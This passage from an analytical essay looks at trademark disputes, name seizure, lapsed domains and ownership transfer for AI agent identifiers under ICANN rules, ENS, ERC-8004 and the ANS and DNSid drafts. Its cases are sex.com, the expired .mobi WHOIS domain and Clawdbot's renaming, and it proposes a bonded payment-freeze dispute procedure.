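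Outsiders can object to a proposed domain ending on four grounds. WIPO decides objections that the ending infringes a trademark or is too similar to another ending, and the International Chamber of Commerce handles the other two kinds. In the 2012 round, WIPO managed 69 trademark objections.

Norfield can't use an objection to keep norfield.agent away from a squatter, because objections apply only to the ending, .agent. If ICANN approves .agent, however, its registry will have to offer the sunrise period and the warnings, and its names will fall under the UDRP and the URS. Norfield would then have more protection for that name than it has for a display name in a directory. The registry could also require every agent under .agent to publish its accountable entity.

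Months of review make sense for 1,615 applications that cost $227,000 each, but in June the ANS register gained that many agents about every 15 hours.

### Names that no panel can seize

Suppose a panel rules that an impostor must give up norfield-payments.eth. No registrar could carry out the order, and neither could the ENS contracts that sell names. A court could order a known holder to transfer the name and punish a refusal, but it could do little against an anonymous one.

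ERC-8004 numbers pose the same problem, unless someone who could replace the identity contract's code were willing to do it over one dispute.

Other people can still make the name much less useful:

| Who acts | What they can do | What the impostor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet makers and resolver services | Refuse to look up the name, or show a warning | Customers who use other software |
| Marketplaces and directories | Remove the listing | Customers who have the address already |
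| Web hosts and registrars | Shut down the ordinary web address where the agent takes work | The name or number, which can point to a new address |
| Payment networks | Refuse the agent | Payments outside the network, such as x402 |

For many agents, the web host matters most, because an ERC-8004 number leads to a file that can list ordinary web addresses. If the impostor's agent runs at norfield-payments.example, a URS or UDRP complaint can still target that domain name where those rules apply, although it can't affect the number.

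Panels also treat domain names and blockchain names separately. In a 2025 WIPO case, a registrant argued that a disputed domain name belonged to a blockchain token platform and that any challenge would infringe rights in that technology. The panel found this irrelevant to who should hold the domain name. So a squatter can't defend a domain name by pointing to a token. Norfield's ownership of norfield.example also doesn't entitle it to norfield.eth.

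Supporters see it as a strength that nobody can seize a name, and for some holders it is. This protection would have helped Neil Fraser, who nearly lost a .name address, and it would protect a critic of a powerful company from a panel's order.

But the same protection covers a thief who steals Norfield's key, whereas a domain holder whose name is stolen can at least ask a registrar or a court for help.

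This seems to me a defect for an agent that takes payments, but relying parties can mostly work around it. If they learn quickly that norfield-payments.eth is in dispute, their software can refuse to pay it, even if the holder keeps the name. If Norfield's own name were stolen, the loss would be harder to make up for, because customers would have to replace the identifier they have on file.

### A possible procedure

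The following proposal, which no register has adopted, borrows the short deadlines and the penalties of the URS but freezes payments at the start of the case instead of the end.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for permission | Seconds | The register asks the agent for a statement signed with a key on the complainant's own domain |
| Freeze | One hour | If there is no valid statement and the complainant has posted a bond, payment software holds large payments to the agent |
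| Panel | Five days | One panelist, chosen at random, decides whether the agent passes itself off as the complainant's |
| Appeal | 14 days to file | Three panelists from another provider rehear the case |

The request for permission should settle the easiest cases. If an agent claims to work for Zelle, its operator should be able to produce a signature from Zelle's domain, which software can check in a fraction of a second. The bookkeeping firm has no such signature and doesn't need one. It would instead send the panel its card, with the statement that it is independent.

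The freeze should depend on what is at stake. Suppose a complaint has a chance p of being right. Letting a fake continue costs its victims V, and freezing an honest agent costs its owner L. Freezing does less harm on average when

p × V > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (V + L).

If a freeze costs an honest agent $2,000, freezing a $50,000 invoice payment makes sense when more than about 4% of such complaints are right. For a $900 order of paper, more than about 69% would have to be right, so the freeze should hold only large payments and let small ones through with a warning.

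The bond keeps rivals from abusing the freeze. If stopping Norfield's invoices for five days is worth $2,000 to a competitor, and panels recognize 80% of dishonest complaints, the bond has to exceed $2,000 / 0.8, or $2,500. As under the URS, a complainant should lose its bond only for a deliberate falsehood. A small business that made an honest mistake would get the money back, and its bank or insurer could post the bond for it.

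The agent's owner shouldn't be able to end the freeze by posting a bond of the same size, because an impostor expecting $50,000 would risk $2,500. The payments should stay on hold until the panel decides, which would delay an honest wholesaler by a few days.

The panel would judge the agent's display name, description and conduct as well as its address. The UDRP can't do this for the fake Zelle agent. The panel would suspend the agent without transferring anything. An owner who missed the notice could reply within six months, as under the URS, but large payments would stay frozen until the panel reheard the case.

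Somebody would have to pay the panelists. If a case costs $1,000 and 1% of agents end up in one, the cost is $10 for each registered agent, which equals the fee that would deter ordinary squatters. If agents were disputed at the same rate as domain names, the cost would be about 16 cents each.

Far more parties would have to agree than ICANN needed for the UDRP, because ICANN could write its policy into the contracts of every registrar it accredited. Nobody accredits all the companies that host, list or pay agents:

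| Who would have to agree | What they would accept | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authorities and agent hosts | Putting the procedure into their customers' contracts | The cost, and complaints from customers |
| Directories and marketplaces | Marking disputed agents within minutes | They have little staff for moderation |
| Payment networks and wallet makers | Holding the payments | Merchants dislike delays |
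| WIPO or another provider | Running panels on a five-day schedule | It needs panelists on call |

The ANS draft's event feed can already signal directories to drop an agent and later restore it. Under the draft, outside services would also score agents using "dispute flags" that update in seconds. The Linux Foundation's ANS project could extend both to cover a panel's orders, although the foundation can't force a directory or a payment company to follow them.

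A dispute process could cover blockchain registers without changing their smart contracts. A panel could post its ruling as a tagged entry in ERC-8004's reputation register, where the agent's owner can't delete it. Fake entries are easy to post there, so customers' software would have to accept only rulings posted from the panel's known address.

A shared host would be the easiest place to start. If GoDaddy controls helpagent.club, as it appears to, it could apply the whole procedure to the agents there under its own terms, without anyone else's agreement. It could also publish how long each freeze took and how many frozen agents turned out to be honest.

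## What should happen when a name changes hands?

A freeze starts with a complaint, so somebody first has to notice that an agent is a fake. This is hardest when the name is genuine and only its holder has changed. Suppose a customer recorded norfield.example when it signed a contract with Norfield in 2023, and its payment agent checks that address today. The certificate is valid, the server holds the matching key, and the domain matches the one on file. These checks show only that the agent is dealing with whoever controls norfield.example now, so they would give the same result if Norfield had sold the domain, forgotten to renew it or lost it to a thief. The new holder wouldn't need a look-alike name, because the customer's agent would send the money to the address on file.

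### A forged letter

In 1994, when domain names were free, Gary Kremen registered sex.com by emailing Network Solutions, then the only registrar for .com. He listed his business, Online Classifieds, as the owner and himself as the contact.

Stephen Cohen had served time for impersonating a bankruptcy lawyer. In late 1995, according to SCL's *The Conversion of Sex.com* (1998), he persuaded the registrar, Network Solutions, to transfer sex.com to him. Judge Kozinski describes how in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). Cohen sent in a letter that Online Classifieds had supposedly written to him. According to the letter, the company had dismissed Kremen and was giving up the name, and Cohen could have it. The stated reason for going through Cohen was that Online Classifieds had no internet connection. Network Solutions did not try to contact Kremen. When he complained some time later, it told him it was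 too late to undo the transfer.

The registrar had Kremen's contact details but accepted the word of the person who stood to gain from the transfer. An email to the address on file would probably have exposed the forgery.

A trial court returned the name to Kremen and ordered Cohen to pay $65 million. Cohen moved his money offshore and fled, so Kremen also sued the registrar, Network Solutions. In 2003 a US appeals court rejected his contract claims, partly because he had paid nothing for the name. But it held that a domain name is property, and that a registrar that gives one away can be liable for conversion, the civil wrong of disposing of someone else's property, even if the registrar was not careless. Judge Kozinski answered the worry that liability would raise fees by noting that a bank could also lower its ATM fees if it stopped paying security guards. The court sent the case back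 without deciding what Network Solutions owed.

The ruling applies California law, but its reasoning matters for agent registers that give addresses away. Under the court's test, property must be precisely definable, one party must be able to control it exclusively, and that party must have a legitimate claim to do so. Norfield.example would pass, but a free address under helpagent.club probably wouldn't, because the owner of helpagent.club can delete it. An operator whose free address went to an impostor might therefore have neither a contract claim nor a property claim.

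### A lapsed domain that software still trusted

A registrant's right to a name lasts only for the registration period, according to GoDaddy's *Domain management concepts*. If the holder stops paying, a stranger can get the name without forging anything.

The registry for .mobi once ran its WHOIS server, which provides records of who holds a domain, at whois.dotmobiregistry.net. It later moved the service to whois.nic.mobi, and the old domain lapsed in December 2023. Identity Digital, which now runs .mobi (Murphy, 2024, *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires*), has since proposed DNSid.

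Researchers at the security company watchTowr bought the old domain for about $20 and put their own WHOIS server there on August 30, 2024. By September 4, more than 135,000 systems had sent it 2.5 million queries, according to watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024). The queries came from government mail servers and security companies, among others, because many programs have WHOIS server addresses written into their code and nobody had updated them.

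Some CAs also verified control of a domain by emailing a link to the contact address listed in WHOIS. The researchers set their server to list a watchTowr address as the contact for microsoft.mobi, and the CA GlobalSign offered to send the link there. The researchers stopped there and did not obtain a certificate. Another CA, Entrust, was querying the correct server. GlobalSign's incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2024) identified 264 certificates, for domains under 14 endings, whose checks it could no longer rely on.

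The registry gave up a name that other people's software still depended on, and GlobalSign kept trusting it without checking that the registry still ran it, so nobody had to break into anything. Renewing the domain would have cost the registry a few dollars a year, but the registry no longer needed it, and the consequences of losing it fell on others.

### Clawdbot's old names

The developer Peter Steinberger built an AI agent that people install on their own computers, and it became very popular in January 2026 as Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked him in a friendly email from an employee to change the name quickly. Steinberger asked for two days to find a matching set of account names, domains and package names.

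He settled on Moltbot. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he explains how he tried to keep others from taking the old name on X. He had two browser windows open, one to rename the project's account to Moltbot, which would release the old name, and the other to give the old name to an empty account. In the five seconds between the two clicks, somebody's script took the old name, and the account using it was soon promoting cryptocurrency tokens and serving malware.

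He renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake and lost the old name in about 30 seconds. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, he had reserved the account but not the main package name, and someone took it during the minute or so he needed to upload the new package.

Even though he had friends at GitHub and X, GitHub took a few hours to repair the damage and X took about a day. A paper wholesaler would not have those contacts.

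Steinberger disliked the new name and soon changed it again, to OpenClaw. This time he drew up a list of names to claim in advance, kept the plan secret, invented decoys and paid $10,000 for a business account on X so that he could claim a handle unused since 2016. The accounts moved safely, but somebody copied the project's website and served malware from the copy. He also had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and could not keep redirects on them. He worried that people who followed an old link would reach an error page, search for the project and land on a malicious site.

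Anthropic had a reasonable complaint, since "Clawd" and "Claude" sound the same. The harm came from how the platforms and the trademark settlement handled the old names. The platforms released a name as soon as its holder gave it up, although swapping the two account names in a single operation would have left no gap. The settlement left the agent's users with no safe way to get from the old name to the new one.

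### Slowing a name down

Domain registries and registrars can slow these changes in several ways. The simplest is a registrar lock, which blocks transfers until the customer switches it off, but a thief with the customer's password can switch it off too. A registry lock is stronger because the registry refuses changes until someone confirms them through a separate channel. According to *EPP Delegation Maintenance Automation* (2026), a draft standard, it guards against a compromised customer account and a compromised or malicious registrar. The lock covers the registry's own entry, including which name servers the domain uses. Norfield's software could still publish agent records on those servers, but so could a thief who broke into them.

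Delays work differently. ICANN's rules have long kept a domain at its new registrar for 60 days after a move, so that a thief can't pass it quickly through a chain of companies. Delaying the first transfer helps only if the owner finds out in time. If an owner has a chance h of noticing on any given day, a delay of d days catches a share

1 − (1 − h)ᵈ

of thefts. With a 5% chance per day, a five-day delay catches about 23% and a 30-day delay about 79%. If a warning to the contact on file raises the daily chance to 20%, five days are enough to catch 67%. Software that checks the registry's entry every hour would need only a day or so, which makes short delays more useful for agents than for people.

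For an expired .com name, a registrar can let the holder renew late for up to 45 days. A 30-day period usually follows in which only the old holder can recover the name, for a higher fee. Five days after that, anyone can register it. These grace periods protect a holder who forgot to pay. They didn't help in the .mobi case, because the registry no longer wanted the domain, and the researchers bought it about eight months after it lapsed.

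A quarantine keeps a released name away from everyone for a while, whereas the premium that ENS adds to expired names only delays the sale until somebody values the name enough to pay it. It is hard to decide how long a quarantine should last. The .mobi registry had moved its service years before, yet 76,000 internet addresses contacted the old service's address within a few hours after researchers put a server there. A registry could base the length on use. Its servers receive lookups for a name even after the registration ends, so it could hold the name until those lookups fell close to zero. Automated scanners would keep looking up some names indefinitely, so the rule would also need an upper limit, perhaps five years.

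Never reusing a name is the safest rule, but every failed company would then take its name out of use for good. The rule suits identifiers that nobody chooses, such as ERC-8004 numbers or the random host names in GoDaddy's register. For chosen names, a less restrictive option is to save the registration date along with the name. If a stranger registered norfield.example after it expired and went back on sale, the new registration date would reveal the change. The date would stay the same if the name were sold or stolen, or if a registrar auctioned it before deleting it.

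| Rule | sex.com | The old .mobi domain | Clawdbot's account names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Yes, if unlocking had required Kremen's consent | No, the registry let it go | No, Steinberger was making the change |
| Warning and delay | Yes, Kremen could have objected | No | No |
| Grace period | No, the name hadn't expired | No, it passed unused | No, the names hadn't expired |
| Quarantine | No, the name went straight to Cohen | Only one longer than eight months | Yes |
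| No reuse | No | Yes | Yes |

Platforms that issue account names could quarantine released names with almost no downside, since hardly any honest newcomer needs a name that somebody gave up seconds ago.

### How ANS and DNSid handle a new holder

The ANS draft from Courtney and colleagues has three ways to detect that someone else now controls a domain, and each has a gap:

1. The registration authority repeats its domain check at every renewal and new version. A buyer or thief passes this check as easily as Norfield did, so it exposes a change only when the old operator tries to renew and fails.
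2. Monitors watch the registrant's entry in the public registration data. But registrars have to hide personal details there, as a contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, explains. If both the old and the new entry are hidden, they may look identical.
3. The registration authority must revoke the old registration when a new operator appears at the same host. But it compares operators by a number that it assigns itself, so it may miss a buyer who registers with another authority.

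A new holder who registers nothing triggers only the first two. The sample registration in the draft runs for seven months, so Norfield's entry could stay active long after it lost the domain. A customer who runs only the Bronze check wouldn't notice the change, but one who runs the Gold check would still be fairly safe, since the stranger's server would present a certificate that doesn't match the one in the log.

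Revocation also doesn't settle what happens to Norfield's good record. Courtney and colleagues expect outside services to build each agent's reputation under its host name, so that the reputation carries over to new versions. They leave the scoring to a companion specification, and their draft doesn't require those services to reset an agent's reputation when control changes.

DNSid seems better suited to this problem because its log was designed to show who was accountable for an agent on a past date. Identity Digital also describes DNSid as a record of transfers, but Ihsanullah's June draft leaves transfers of an agent between accountable entities to a future extension. The log records keys and the accountable entity's domain name, and that name can be sold.

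Here is how both drafts would treat four events at Norfield:

| Event | ANS | DNSid |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer acquires the whole company | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| A buyer acquires only norfield.example and the agents | The old registration ends if the buyer registers with the same authority | Nothing changes if the signing keys are part of the sale; otherwise the agents start new histories |
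| The domain expires and a stranger registers it | The old registration ends after repeated failed checks, or when the stranger registers | The old record fails, but the stranger can start a new one naming norfield.example |
| A trademark owner makes Norfield change its name and domain | New registrations, which only a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) links to the old ones | New identities with no history |

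The rule suggested earlier, that a payment agent should accept any valid DNSid record naming norfield.example, is too weak. The stranger who took over the expired domain also has a valid record, so the agent would pay the stranger. The customer should save the first log entry of the supplier's agent along with the domain, and treat an agent with a different first entry as a new supplier. Ihsanullah notes that a short history is a warning sign, and it would be the only one in this case.

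Honest buyers can have trouble too. Another NANOG mailing list contributor recalls having to use old contact records at least three times to recover domains after mergers. Most registries are now moving to a smaller set of data, and registrars are deleting the extra contacts. If the only remaining contact is a Norfield employee who left before the sale, the buyer may struggle to renew the domain or pass a new check.

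When a company is forced to change its name, ANS can update the legal name in one record without registering the company's agents again. It can't do the same for a domain, because the domain is part of every agent's identifier. Both drafts could add an entry, signed with both the old name's key and the new name's key, stating that the agent has moved. The old address also needs a notice for people and software that arrive there. The URS already requires registries to point suspended names to a page about the suspension. A page that gave the new address for a year, with no advertising, would protect the agent's users with little harm to the trademark owner.

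### Name, key or company?

Norfield's track record has to belong to something, and an attacker can get hold of each of the candidates:

| The record follows | What Norfield gains | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The name | It can change keys and contractors freely | Buy, steal or re-register the name and inherit the record |
| The key | It keeps its record if it loses the domain | Copy the key and inherit the record |
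| The legal entity | It keeps its record under a new name and new keys | Buy a dormant company with a clean record, or found a new one to escape a bad record |

A record that follows the name is the easiest to buy, because whoever buys the name gets the record too. A customer might refuse suppliers with less than 90 days in the log, but would still accept an impostor who bought a lapsed domain with five years of good reviews, unless the scoring service had reset them.

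The seller of an agent can keep a copy of its key, so the buyer should replace the key immediately. Under DNSid, however, the old key has to sign for the new one, so the seller could use the copy to sign a competing replacement. If the sale included the accountable entity's key, the buyer can still revoke the agent, but revocation ends the history the buyer paid for.

Companies are slower and more expensive to trade than names or keys, and the sale leaves paperwork. But a fraudster with a bad record could start a new company within days and for little money, as Carroll did when he founded a second Stripe for $100. Tying records to companies also excludes people who publish agents without having a company, such as students.

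For a $50,000 invoice, I would tie the record to the company and use the name and the key to check each other. If Norfield changes its domain, it signs the new address with its existing key. If it changes its key, it publishes the new one on its existing domain. Either way, the customer's software warns the contact named in the contract and waits a few days before making a large payment under the new arrangement. A thief who has only the domain can't sign with Norfield's key, and one who has only the key can't publish on its domain. A thief with both could still get through, so the warning has to reach a person. For weather data at a cent per request, the key alone is enough.

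If a different company takes over the name and the agents, signatures can't prove which company controls them, because the buyer may hold every key the seller held. The customer should treat the buyer as a new supplier. The old record can stay readable, with the date when Norfield's responsibility ended.

The remaining case is the sale of the whole company, where the name, keys and legal entity stay the same and only the people in charge change. Commercial contracts often include a change-of-control clause, which requires a supplier to tell its customers about new owners. A payment agent could act on such a notice if it arrived as a signed log entry, but neither ANS nor DNSid defines such an entry.
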